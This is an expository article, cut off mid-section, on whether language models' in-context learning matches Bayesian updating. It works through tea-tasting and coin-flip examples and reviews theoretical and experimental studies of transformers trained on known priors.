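# Do AI systems update like Bayesians or fit fixed patterns?

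## Fitting a pattern and updating a probability

A language model is a computer program that takes text as input and gives a probability for each way the text might continue. Its developers fit billions of internal numbers, called weights, to a very large body of writing, and normally don't change them afterward. The model's predictions still change with its input. For example, it may give one probability of heads after a record of ten coin flips and quite a different one after ten more. Bayesian updating is the standard account in statistics and philosophy of how probabilities should change in response to evidence, and researchers have been asking whether the changes in a language model's predictions fit that account or only resemble it.

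Bayesian and frequentist statisticians disagree about what a probability is and how to judge a method, but both revise their conclusions when new data arrive. Neither school would recommend continuing to use a pattern fitted to old data when new data increasingly contradict it, so the difference between updating and fitting a fixed pattern is not the difference between the two schools.

### Bayes' rule

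The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) works through an example. A student claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. An experimenter prepares five cups, tossing a fair coin to decide the order in each, and the student gets all five right. Suppose there are only two hypotheses. Either she is guessing and has a 1/2 chance of being right on each cup, or she has some ability and her chance is 3/4.

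The calculation starts from a *prior*, the probabilities of the hypotheses before the evidence arrives. The encyclopedia's experimenter is sceptical and gives ability 1/3 and guessing 2/3. Next comes the *likelihood*, which is how probable the observed evidence is if a given hypothesis is true. Five right answers have probability (3/4)⁵, about 0.24, if she has the ability, and (1/2)⁵, about 0.03, if she is guessing. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one:

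P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, the bar means "given", and P(E) is the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all the hypotheses. The result is the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence. For the student's ability, it is 243/307, or about 0.79.

To forecast the sixth cup, the experimenter weights the student's chance of being right under each hypothesis by the posterior. Her chance is 0.75 if she has the ability and 0.50 if she doesn't, so the forecast is 0.79 × 0.75 + 0.21 × 0.50, or about 0.70. This is the *posterior predictive*, the probability of the next observation averaged over the hypotheses. No student in the example has a true rate of 0.70. The forecast falls between the two possible rates because the experimenter is still unsure whether the student has the ability.

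The answer depends heavily on the prior, which Bayes' rule does not supply. An experimenter who began by giving the ability a probability of 1/100 would end, after the same five cups, at about 0.07. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that Bayesians disagree about how much freedom to allow in choosing a prior. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians add requirements, typically that probability be spread evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Without some such restriction, there are permitted priors on which seeing a hundred black ravens in a row makes it *less* probable that the next one will be black. This makes it hard to test whether a language model updates correctly, because an odd answer may come from faulty updating or from correct updating on an odd prior, and the answer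 alone does not show which.

### What frequentists do

For a frequentist, a probability is a long-run relative frequency. A one-half chance of heads means that about half of a long series of similar tosses would land heads. A hypothesis is either true or false, so it has no such frequency, and the frequentist doesn't assign a probability to the student's ability. A frequentist can still analyze the tea test by working out how often the procedure would go wrong over many repetitions.

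Suppose the experimenter credits a student with the ability only if she gets all five cups right. About 3% of students who merely guess (one in 32) will pass. Statisticians call wrongly crediting a guesser a type I error, and they customarily cap its rate at 5%. Failing a student who does have the ability is a type II error. A student whose true rate is 3/4 passes only 24% of the time, so five cups are a rather poor test for her. Neither percentage is the probability that a particular student was guessing, because that also depends on how common the ability is among the students who take the test, which is the kind of information a prior contains.

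Jerzy Neyman, who built much of this theory with Egon Pearson around 1930, looked back on it in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977) and described three steps. A researcher establishes that some relative frequencies are stable, guesses at a chance mechanism that would produce them and checks the guess, and then uses the mechanism to derive "rules of adjusting our actions" to the observations. Neyman suggested, half-jokingly, that the first frequentist was a crook who loaded a die and then had to toss it many times to find out how it behaved. He also wrote that new findings sooner or later show the guessed mechanism to be inadequate, and the researcher must then change it or drop it. His example is genetics, which has moved a long way from Mendel's original scheme. Frequentism as Neyman described it therefore seems to include revising a model after fitting it.

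Frequentists also express uncertainty, for example with confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the 95% applies to the method and not to any single interval, which either contains the true value or does not.

Frequentists and Bayesians can reach different conclusions from the same data. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a student gets five cups right and then one wrong. One researcher had planned to serve six cups, and another had planned to stop at the first mistake or after six cups, whichever came first. If the student is guessing, the chance of five or more right answers under the first plan is 7 in 64, too high to reject guessing at the 5% level. Under the second plan, the chance of getting at least the first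 five right is 2 in 64, so the second researcher can reject guessing. The frequentist results differ because the test also counts outcomes that could have occurred but didn't. Bayes' rule uses only the probability of the observed outcome, so with the prior of 1/3 both researchers reach the same posterior, about 0.65. Some statisticians consider the frequentist's sensitivity to the plan absurd, while others see it as a protection against opportunistic stopping.

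### Twenty flips of a coin

A coin example shows that little of this disagreement is about whether to update. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias ten times, gets 7 heads, and has to estimate the probability of heads on the next flip.

The simplest frequentist estimate is the bias that makes the observed flips most probable, which is the observed proportion, 7/10 = 0.70. A *plug-in estimate* uses this single value for the forecast as if it were known to be right.

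A Bayesian needs a prior over θ, the coin's chance of heads, which can be anything from 0 to 1. One choice is the uniform prior, which favours no value. The likelihood of the ten flips is θ⁷(1 − θ)³, and because the prior is flat, the posterior has the same shape. Averaging θ over that posterior gives 8/12, or 0.667. In general, after k heads in n flips, the uniform prior leads to a forecast of (k + 1)/(n + 2). The prior acts like two extra flips, one head and one tail, and pulls the forecast a little towards one half.

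Now ten more flips produce only 2 heads. The total is 9 heads in 20.

| Method | Forecast after 10 flips | Forecast after 20 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the first ten flips, then frozen | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Observed frequency, refitted | 0.70 | 9/20 = 0.45 |
| Bayes, uniform prior | 8/12 = 0.667 | 10/22 = 0.455 |
| Bayes, strong prior for a fair coin | 57/110 = 0.518 | 59/120 = 0.492 |

In the last column, the frozen fit is far from every other value. Any frequentist would refit to the new flips, and the refitted frequency is within half a percentage point of the Bayesian forecast from a uniform prior. So if a language model changes its forecast as flips come in, we can rule out the frozen fit, but we have almost no reason to prefer Bayes' rule to simple counting as an explanation.

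The two methods can be told apart where the prior matters. After a single flip that lands heads, the observed frequency is 1, so using it as a forecast means being certain that every later flip will land heads. Updating from the uniform prior gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. Similarly, the best-fitting success rate for the tea student who got five out of five is 100%, which hardly anyone would believe. With a stronger prior, the two methods' forecasts take longer to converge. The prior in the last row of the table counts for as much as 50 heads and 50 tails already seen, and ten surprising flips barely shift that forecast. A belief's *evidence weight* is the number of new observations it is worth, which is 2 for the uniform prior and 100 for the strong one.

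Bayes' rule also gives a full probability distribution over the coin's possible biases, which shows how much uncertainty remains. From the uniform prior, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.89 after ten flips and 0.33 after twenty. A frequentist can put a confidence interval around 0.70 or 0.45, but will not assign a probability to this particular coin favouring heads. The Bayesian calculation can also be done in stages, since using the posterior from the first ten flips as the prior for the next ten gives the same result, 10/22, as using all twenty flips at once.

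### Fixed weights, changing context

Training a language model is fitting in the ordinary statistical sense. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. The training program then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows, which is about 0.36 if that probability was 0.70 and about 2.3 if it was 0.10. The program calculates how a slight change to each weight would alter the penalty, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and to do well on tasks that people or other programs can score.

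The fitting stops once a model is in use. Changing the weights requires another training run, with its own data and computation. A single set of weights also serves many users at once, and developers want the weights they release to be the ones they tested. Products that seem to remember a user from one day to the next commonly save notes and insert them into the model's input, without changing the weights.

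That input, called the *context*, is everything the model reads before it answers, including instructions, earlier conversation, documents and examples. If a user supplies a few English words with invented translations that follow a regular scheme, a capable model will often apply the scheme to a new word, even though the scheme appeared nowhere in its training text. *In-context learning* is a change in a model's predictions caused by its context, with no change to its weights.

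A fixed formula can give different answers for different inputs. The formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) gives 0.667 after one record of flips and 0.455 after another, because k and n are inputs. A network's weights also amount to a fixed formula, and its input is the context. Training might have fitted a formula that gives 0.70 whatever the recent flips were, one that counts heads, or one that closely tracks Bayes' rule, and there is a mathematical argument that training on prediction favors the Bayesian kind. So knowing that a model consists of patterns fitted to old text does not settle whether it updates, because the fitted pattern may itself be a way of updating.

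### What "changing information" can mean

The question of whether a model copes with changing information can refer to any of three situations, and good performance in one does not predict good performance in the others.

The coin example is a case of *more evidence about a fixed unknown*. The coin has the same bias throughout, so the second ten flips add to the evidence from the first ten, and every flip counts equally regardless of order.

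Sometimes *the unknown itself changes*. Suppose someone swapped the coin after the tenth flip. The first ten results are then worthless for predicting the next one, and a uniform prior applied to the second ten alone gives 3/12, or 0.25. The calculation that gave 0.455 was correct for a single coin, but Bayes' rule can't correct a false assumption that all the hypotheses share. A Bayesian can handle this by including a swap among the hypotheses from the start. Someone who simply gave recent flips more weight than old ones would predict better here than a Bayesian who assumed one coin, but worse if the coin had not been swapped.

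New context can also contradict what a model learned in training. For example, a model may have learned who runs a certain company, and a document in its context names somebody else. The training text in effect supplies the prior, and the document is the evidence. How far the model should update depends on how reliable such documents are. If the model assigns a probability of 0.01 to the company having a new head, and such a document is 50 times as likely to appear if there is a new head as if there isn't, Bayes' rule raises the probability to about 0.34. If the document is 1,000 times as likely, the probability rises to about 0.91. So a model could be updating correctly whether it keeps its old answer or changes it. To test whether it updates like a Bayesian, an experimenter needs an estimate of the document's reliability. Treating one response as correct regardless of reliability only measures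 how readily the model follows or resists the context.

### Bayes' theorem and the passage of time

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that the mathematics does not require the move from prior to posterior made in all these examples. Bayes' theorem relates probabilities that a person holds at one time. Suppose that on Monday someone gives a probability of 0.2 to "the flight is late and it snows" and 0.4 to "it snows". Her Monday probability for a late flight *given* snow is then 0.5. If it snows on Tuesday, the axioms of probability do not require her to give a late flight 0.5 that day. She could choose 0.9, as long as her other Tuesday probabilities are consistent with it.

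A further rule, which philosophers call conditionalization, closes the gap. When you learn E and nothing else, your new probabilities should be the ones you previously held given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as setting to zero the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes and scaling up the rest by a common factor, which preserves their ratios. It lists the rule as one of two core Bayesian norms, alongside the requirement that probabilities obey the axioms at each moment. The best-known defence of the rule is that someone who plans to update in any other way will accept a set of bets, some before the evidence and some after, that together lose money whatever happens. Not every philosopher agrees that being vulnerable to such bets is a fault of reasoning. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of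 something in poor light, where there is no E to treat as simply true.

Hacking's distinction gives two ways to test a language model. A researcher can check whether its probabilities agree with one another at one moment, which is called *coherence*, or whether they change correctly when evidence arrives. A model could pass the first check and fail the second. For example, when asked in advance about the tea student, it might give a probability of 0.79 that she has the ability if she gets five cups right, but then give 0.60 after being shown five right answers. Its probabilities for ability and for guessing could still add up to one both times.

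That failure can occur in the numbers a model writes out in its answers, but not in the same form in the probabilities it gives to tokens. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives a probability for any whole text, and the forecast after a given opening is automatically the conditional probability of the continuation under that distribution. At this level, a model with fixed weights conditionalizes by construction. But so does the frozen forecast of 0.70, which is what Bayes' rule prescribes for someone who was certain from the start that the coin's bias was 0.70 and so would not change their forecast after any run of tails. The more informative question about token probabilities is therefore what prior and likelihoods a model's forecasts imply, and whether these suit the process that produced the data.

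## Why training on fixed data can produce a system that updates

The prior that a model's forecasts imply comes from its training data. For example, suppose a network is trained on a large collection of coin-flip records, half from a coin with a 0.25 chance of heads and half from a coin with a 0.75 chance. The records don't have labels for which coin produced them. The network is trained to predict each next flip, with the same logarithmic penalty as a language model. The training program contains no instruction to identify coins, but the network can reach the lowest average penalty only if its forecasts depend on which coin the earlier flips make more likely.

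### Two coins

Among 2,560 records, 1,280 from each coin, about 240 begin heads, heads, tails. The 0.75 coin produces that opening with probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 9/64, which gives about 180 records. The 0.25 coin produces it with probability 3/64, which gives about 60. The fourth flip lands heads in about 135 of the 180 and about 15 of the 60, for a total of 150 out of 240, or 0.625.

Bayes' rule gives the same figure. The prior is 1/2 for each coin and the likelihoods are 9/64 and 3/64, so the posterior probability of the 0.75 coin is 9/12, or 0.75. The posterior predictive is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. The two calculations agree because each coin's posterior probability is its share of the matching records.

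Other forecasts cost more on these 240 records:

| Method | Forecast of heads after H, H, T | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One number fitted to all flips, context ignored | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Bias of the more probable coin (a plug-in estimate) | 0.750 | 0.700 |
| Frequency of heads so far | 0.667 | 0.665 |
| Posterior predictive | 0.625 | 0.662 |

The fit that ignores context always predicts 0.5, which describes neither coin. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls such an average a phantom population. Treating the likelier coin as certain does slightly worse still, because the penalty is heavy in the quarter of cases where that choice is wrong.

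Counting heads gives nearly the same predictions as Bayes' rule after three flips, but the two can differ later. Each head multiplies the odds on the 0.75 coin by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After the twenty flips from the earlier example, with 9 heads and 11 tails, the odds on the 0.75 coin are 1 to 9 and the posterior predictive is 0.30, while the observed frequency is 0.45. Bayes' rule gives 0.30 because this collection contains only two kinds of coin, and a record with more tails than heads probably comes from the 0.25 coin.

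The best predictor for the whole collection fits on one line. If d is the number of heads so far minus the number of tails, the forecast is

0.25 + 0.5 × 3^d / (1 + 3^d)

A network whose frozen weights compute this formula updates exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes.

### The general argument

The same reasoning works for any collection of sequences. Let c be a context, let p(y | c) be the proportion of sequences beginning with c that continue with the token y, and let q(y | c) be the network's forecast. The average penalty in that context is

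−Σ p(y | c) log q(y | c) = −Σ p(y | c) log p(y | c) + Σ p(y | c) log [p(y | c) / q(y | c)]

where the sums run over all possible next tokens. The first term on the right does not involve the forecast, so the network can't reduce it. The second term is the KL divergence between the true proportions and the forecast, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The best forecast in context c is therefore p(y | c) itself. A predictor that reads the context can give a different forecast in each one, so the lowest average penalty overall comes from doing this in every context.

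Now suppose each sequence comes from one of several sources, written θ, as each record came from one of two coins. Splitting the proportion by source gives

p(y | c) = Σ p(y | θ, c) × p(θ | c)

and p(θ | c), the share of the sequences beginning with c that come from source θ, is proportional to p(c | θ) × p(θ). That is a likelihood times a prior, so p(y | c) is the posterior predictive. The prior p(θ) is the share of each source in the training data.

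*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) proves this result for networks trained on simulated datasets. Nagler adds that usually no setting of the weights reproduces the posterior predictive exactly. The best available setting is then the one whose predictions have the smallest average KL divergence from it, and practical training stops before reaching even that setting. The proof establishes the target of training, but only experiments can show how close a trained network comes to it.

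### From coins to documents

Nobody has a list of the sources of real text. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that each document has a hidden concept, which plays the role of the coin. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict a document's later sentences well, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the examples are evidence for the biography concept, and the posterior predictive favours "Polish". On this account, the examples identify a concept that the model already learned in training.

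The difficulty is that such a prompt does not resemble a training document. In a biography, an occupation would normally follow "German", and another person's name would be very unlikely. Xie and colleagues therefore had to show that the inference survives these unnatural joins. They compare every rival concept θ with the correct one, θ*, through the average log-likelihood ratio per example:

r = (1/n) × log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)]

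The rival's posterior weight relative to the correct concept is their prior ratio multiplied by exp(n × r), where n is the number of examples. If r settles at a negative value, this weight shrinks exponentially, as the wrong coin's does when one face keeps coming up. Each example adds evidence for the correct concept, but each join between examples can add misleading evidence. For every rival, the theorem requires the evidence for the correct concept per example to exceed the possible error. Longer examples help because they carry more evidence per join.

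The theorem also rests on these assumptions:

- A hidden Markov model generates the text. This is a chance process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each, and the concept sets the probabilities of the moves.
- The language model fits the distribution of its training text exactly.
- The prompt's concept is one of those in the training data.
- The separator between examples, such as a line break, always signals a separator state and is not much more likely under one concept than under another.
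- The examples begin in much the same way as text that follows a separator in training.
- Under the correct concept, no move between states and no token is impossible.

Under these conditions, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible answer as the number of examples grows. The guarantee covers only which answer the model ranks first, so its probabilities may still be poorly calibrated after, say, five examples. If some concepts are too similar to tell apart, some error may remain, but Xie and colleagues show that, under further conditions, it shrinks as the examples get longer.

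They also built an artificial language with five concepts and trained networks on 1,000 documents totaling about ten million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples in the prompt. When the training data contained only one concept, extra examples did not improve accuracy, as the coin case would suggest, since with a single coin there is nothing to infer. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from training.

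One of their comparisons shows that the training penalty only loosely constrains behaviour on prompts. A 12-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) and an LSTM (an older design that reads one token at a time) had nearly the same average penalty on held-out text, 1.33 and 1.35 respectively. On 64-example prompts, however, the transformer was 81% accurate and the LSTM 96%. Such prompts are so improbable under the training distribution that errors on them add almost nothing to the average penalty. The order of the examples also mattered, a problem that consistency tests on real models examine.

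### The part of the error that training cannot remove

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, drop the hidden Markov model and work with numbers. To make a training prompt, they choose a type of task, such as linear regression, and then a particular function of that type. The prompt lists several inputs with their noisy outputs and ends with a new input. They score predictions by squared error, for which the best forecast is the posterior mean, the average of the possible function values weighted by the posterior. For any predictor at all,

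average squared error = average squared distance from the posterior mean + average posterior variance

The first term is called the Bayes gap. The second term, the spread of the posterior, is the same for every predictor, and only more context can reduce it.

The two coins show how the terms trade off. Let the target be the coin's true chance of heads. The frozen forecast of 0.5 is off by 0.25 for either coin, which gives a squared error of 0.0625. After heads, heads, tails, the posterior variance accounts for 0.0469 of this and the Bayes gap for 0.0156, so even a perfect predictor would still have three quarters of the error. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the posterior variance is down to 0.003 and the Bayes gap is 0.0595. Ignoring the context adds more error as the context becomes more informative.

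Wakayama and Suzuki then bound each term. For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight, the Bayes gap after training is at most of the order of

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

leaving out logarithmic factors. N is the number of training prompts, p the number of examples in each, m the number of features the network computes from an example, d the dimension of an example, and α a measure of how smoothly the Bayes forecast varies with the data. More features allow a closer approximation but need more training data. For the posterior variance, they show that wrong task types lose their weight exponentially fast as examples accumulate, if each example on average counts against every wrong type. What remains is no larger than the worst-case error of the best method designed for the correct type.

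The theory was tested on a GPT-2-style transformer, using a mixture of linear and non-linear tasks whose exact Bayes forecast could be calculated. With enough training, the network's error followed that of the Bayes predictor. After about three examples, it was close to the error of a predictor given the task type in advance. A formula combining N and p explained 91% of the variation in the Bayes gap, compared with 3% for N alone and 2% for p alone, though the single-variable formulas were bound to do badly because both N and p varied in the data.

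The theorems prove less than the word "provably" in the title implies. The split of the error holds for every predictor, including one that always answers 0.5, so it measures how far a network is from Bayes without showing that the distance is small. The bound on that distance covers only the equal-weight architecture and assumes that training finds the parameters with the lowest training error. Wakayama and Suzuki leave to future work the extension to standard attention, in which the weight of each example depends on the rest of the prompt.

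### Ridge regression and gradient descent

Other researchers describe in-context learning as an ordinary estimation algorithm that runs inside the network. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveys this work. Garg and colleagues trained transformers on prompts that each contained examples of a new linear function, and the networks' average error was comparable to that of least squares, the standard way to fit a line. Akyürek and colleagues found that the predictions resembled those of gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares, depending on the network's depth and the noise in the data. They also found that the predictions of large networks approached those of the Bayesian estimator. Bai and colleagues proved that transformers can implement several such algorithms and choose among them based on the data in the prompt.

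In many of these cases the algorithm and the Bayesian calculation give the same answer. Ridge regression fits a line by minimizing the squared errors plus a penalty λ on the squared slope, which pulls the slope towards zero. Suppose outputs follow y = wx plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², and the slopes w in the training data have a Gaussian distribution around zero with variance τ². After some examples, the posterior density of w is proportional to

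exp[−Σ(y − wx)² / 2σ²] × exp[−w² / 2τ²]

The first factor is the likelihood and the second is the prior. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ² turns the search for the most probable slope into the search for the w that minimizes

Σ(y − wx)² + (σ²/τ²) × w²

This is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². Because the posterior is Gaussian, its peak is also its mean, so the ridge prediction for a new input equals the Bayesian one.

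For example, suppose the data are the points (1, 2) and (2, 3), with σ² = τ² = 1, so that λ = 1. The ridge slope is Σxy / (Σx² + λ) = 8/6, or 1.33, while least squares gives 8/5, or 1.60. The prior has the same effect as one extra data point at x = 1, y = 0, much as a uniform prior over a coin's bias acts like two extra flips. Starting from a slope of zero, a single gradient descent step of size 1/6 on half the squared error also gives exactly 8/6. A network that takes a gradient step could therefore also be producing the Bayesian forecast.

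The accounts make different predictions when the prior is not Gaussian. If every slope in training had been either 1 or 2, equally often, the same two points would give a posterior mean of 1.62. Ridge regression cannot produce that value with any penalty, because it only shrinks the least-squares slope, which is 1.60. Noiseless data is far less useful for comparing the accounts, because once the examples determine the line exactly, every prior that allows that line gives the same forecast.

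Zhou and colleagues also review several objections to the claim about gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues found problems with the measures and baselines in an earlier comparison and reported only a weak correlation between in-context learning and gradient descent. Shen and colleagues pointed out that supporting studies had trained networks specifically for in-context learning, or had set weights by hand to values that real models don't have. Fu and colleagues found that transformers converge at the rate of Newton's method, which is exponentially faster than gradient descent. These objections concern how a network computes its forecast and leave open whether that forecast is the Bayesian one.

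### A frequentist explanation

Nagler's analysis challenges the Bayesian reading more directly. He studies a method that Müller and colleagues proposed in 2022. Researchers simulate many small datasets, train a transformer to predict a missing label in each from the remaining rows, freeze it, and then give it a real dataset as context. TabPFN, a network of this kind for classifying tabular data, was trained on datasets of up to about 1,000 rows, yet its predictions continue to improve on larger ones. The log-loss argument can't explain this improvement, because training never penalized errors on datasets that large. Nagler sees no reason to think that the network's output on them matches the posterior predictive of any prior.

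Nagler treats the frozen network as a statistical procedure with a very large number of tuning parameters, which pretraining has adjusted to perform well on the simulated tasks. Its error has two parts. Variance is how much the forecast would change with a different sample from the same population, and bias is how far the average forecast over such samples lies from the truth. In a transformer, the attention weights on the rows add up to one, so the influence of any single row falls as the dataset grows. Nagler proves that the variance of a one-layer transformer then vanishes, whatever its fitted weights are. For the bias to vanish too, the forecast for a case must in the limit depend only on rows close to that case, but standard attention always leaves distant rows some influence.

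TabPFN behaved as predicted in a simulation with 500 datasets. Its variance fell in proportion to one over the number of rows, and its bias fell until about 1,000 rows but did not vanish. Restricting the context to the rows nearest the case in question allowed the bias to keep falling but slightly increased the variance.

Forecasts that improve with more evidence need not be Bayesian, so a test of updating has to check what value the forecasts approach as well as whether they improve. Consider a rule that always forecasts halfway between 0.5 and the observed frequency of heads. With a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, its forecasts become steadier with more flips and settle at 0.70. A Bayesian who started from a uniform prior would approach 0.90.

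A Bayesian target can also meet frequentist standards. In *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train transformers on simulated data to estimate quantities such as the average effect of a treatment, using the posterior mean as the training target. They prove that the posterior mean reaches the best precision frequentist theory allows if the prior is nearly flat on the scale of the sampling error and its complexity grows slowly enough with the sample size. The result also holds for a sufficiently large and well-trained transformer, for nearly all populations drawn from a distribution similar to the training prior. Frequentists usually want a guarantee for one fixed population, which is much harder to give because a network can fail on a rare population and still have a nearly minimal average loss. Ruling that out for every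 such network would require the number of simulated datasets to grow exponentially with the complexity of the prior.

### Limits of the argument

The derivation concerns an ideal predictor on data like its training data. Suppose the ideal two-coin predictor sees 100 flips of a fair coin, and 55 land heads. The odds on the 0.75 coin are then 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. The predictor forecasts 0.75, although the observed frequency is 0.55, because Bayes' rule can only shift probability between the two coins the predictor started with. A real network might do better or worse, because such records are so rare in the training collection that the training penalty hardly constrains its forecasts for them.

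Ordinary gradient training ends with a single setting of the weights, a plug-in estimate. Bayesian updating of the weights would instead start with a prior over all possible settings, keep a posterior over them and average their forecasts. The trained network can express uncertainty about which coin it faces because both coins were in the training data, but nothing in the derivation makes it account for the possibility that those data were unrepresentative. Developers often train language models further on objectives other than predicting the next token of the original text, which may move their forecasts away from the posterior predictive.

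In *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, a philosophical paper about Hume and causal learning, Wu (2026) likewise warns against reading the theorem of Xie and colleagues as a result about arbitrary prompts. Wu mainly argues that Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of a fixed set of events whose meaning is already settled. The rule doesn't add events to the set or explain how a learner came to have the concepts involved. Some richer Bayesian theories allow for new hypotheses, but they need more than the updating rule to do so. In a network, the hypotheses have to come from training.

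Wu also distinguishes having a posterior from using it. In one construction, two systems see the same evidence about a hidden bit, update identically and report the same probabilities for it. In a second task that requires the bit's value, one system uses its posterior and always answers correctly, while the other ignores its posterior and fails whenever the bit is 1. A language model could similarly state the correct probability that the flips come from the 0.75 coin and still forecast the next flip at 0.5.

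## Experiments on small transformers with a known correct answer

Researchers can measure how close a trained network comes to the posterior predictive if they write the program that generates its training data. They pick a family of tasks and a prior over them, train a small transformer on sequences drawn from that prior, freeze its weights and give it new sequences. Since they know the prior and the likelihoods, they can calculate the posterior predictive, which is the correct forecast, at each position and compare it with the network's forecast. They can't do this for a model trained on internet text because they don't know its prior.

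In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2022), Müller and colleagues introduced the networks that Nagler analysed, which they built for practical use. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal used a similar design in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) to find out how far Bayes' rule explains in-context learning.

In one experiment by Panwar and colleagues, every prompt came from a new linear function of ten inputs. The first coefficient was either 3 or −3, with equal probability, and the other nine came from a normal distribution around zero. The correct forecast is the average of the forecasts for the two cases, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A 12-layer transformer's errors almost exactly matched the errors of this average at every prompt length. The researchers also collected the network's predictions for 20 further inputs and solved for the coefficients that would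 produce them. These were almost identical to the coefficients of the Bayesian forecast, so the two agreed in their coefficients as well as their average error.

The same paper also examines where a network's preferences come from, using functions built from waves of different frequencies. When all frequencies were equally common in training, the network showed no preference among the functions that fitted a prompt. When low frequencies were the most common, it favoured them. Both results are what one would expect if the training data supply the prior.

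### Recalling old tasks or solving new ones

Real training data may cover only a limited set of tasks, and a network could do well in training by memorizing them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this possibility in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Before training, they drew M sets of coefficients from a normal distribution, each defining one task, and they built every training prompt from one of these tasks. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and one output, and the outputs had noise with variance σ² = 0.25.

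The estimator with the lowest possible training error considers only the M tasks. Let Sᵢ be the sum of squared errors that task wᵢ makes on the examples so far. The estimated coefficients are then

ŵ = Σ wᵢ exp(−Sᵢ / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−Sᵢ / 2σ²)

where both sums run over the M tasks. This is the average of the tasks weighted by their posterior probabilities, and Raventós and colleagues call it the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. For new tasks from the same normal distribution, the best estimator is ridge regression:

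ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Each row of X contains one example's inputs, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This formula extends the earlier ridge formula to many inputs. The penalty is σ² because the coefficients have variance 1.

A case with one input variable shows how the two estimators differ. Suppose training contained only the slopes 1 and 2, and the noise variance is 1. The prompt gives two examples, at x = 1 and x = 2, that happen to lie exactly on the true line.

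| True slope | dMMSE estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2, which occurred in training | 1.92 | 1.67 |
| 4, which did not | 2.00 | 3.33 |

With more examples from the new line, the ridge estimate would approach 4, while dMMSE can never exceed 2.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like dMMSE. It did as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge. The predictions of dMMSE also move towards ridge as tasks are added, but much more slowly.

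Raventós and colleagues then trained on more sequences while holding the number of tasks, M, fixed, and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below the threshold, extra training sequences made the network more like dMMSE and less like ridge. Above it, they made the network more like ridge, even on the training tasks, where ridge has the higher error. Too little data per task probably doesn't explain this, because the standard training run used 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 per task with 32,768 tasks. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training that network four times as long did not change it.

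The transformer outperformed even a blurred version of dMMSE, which Raventós and colleagues built to test whether the network had simply stored the tasks imprecisely. They replaced each stored task with a normal distribution around it and chose the width that worked best on new tasks.

The word "non-Bayesian" in the title means that the network departed from the best estimator for the prior of its training set, which gives probability 1/M to each of the M tasks and zero to everything else. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, but under a broader prior, the normal distribution from which the tasks were drawn. When the tasks were drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the network approached the best estimator for that distribution, which is not ridge regression. So above the threshold, the network updated much as it would under Bayes' rule, but from a prior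 that covered more tasks than its training data contained. This conflicts with the simplest version of the argument from training loss, because the network's forecasts had a higher training error than the best available ones.

### Why a network might generalize first and memorize later

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They compare transformers with two Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor's prior covers only the D training tasks, while the generalizing predictor's prior is the whole distribution those tasks came from. For linear regression, these predictors are dMMSE and ridge. They also test a classification task and one where the network predicts the next ball drawn from an urn. In the urn task, the generalizing predictor adds one to the count of each type of ball,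 as the uniform prior for a coin adds one head and one tail.

The networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. Those trained on an intermediate number generalized early in training and memorized later, which earlier researchers had called transient generalization.

Wurgaft and colleagues model the forecast of a network after N training steps as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weight on the memorizing predictor is 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), where

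η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training data, and ΔC is the extra penalty for its complexity. Each predictor's complexity is estimated by compressing its code and data and raising the smallest file size to a power β. The formula is Bayes' rule applied to strategies, with the training data as evidence and a prior that favours simple strategies.

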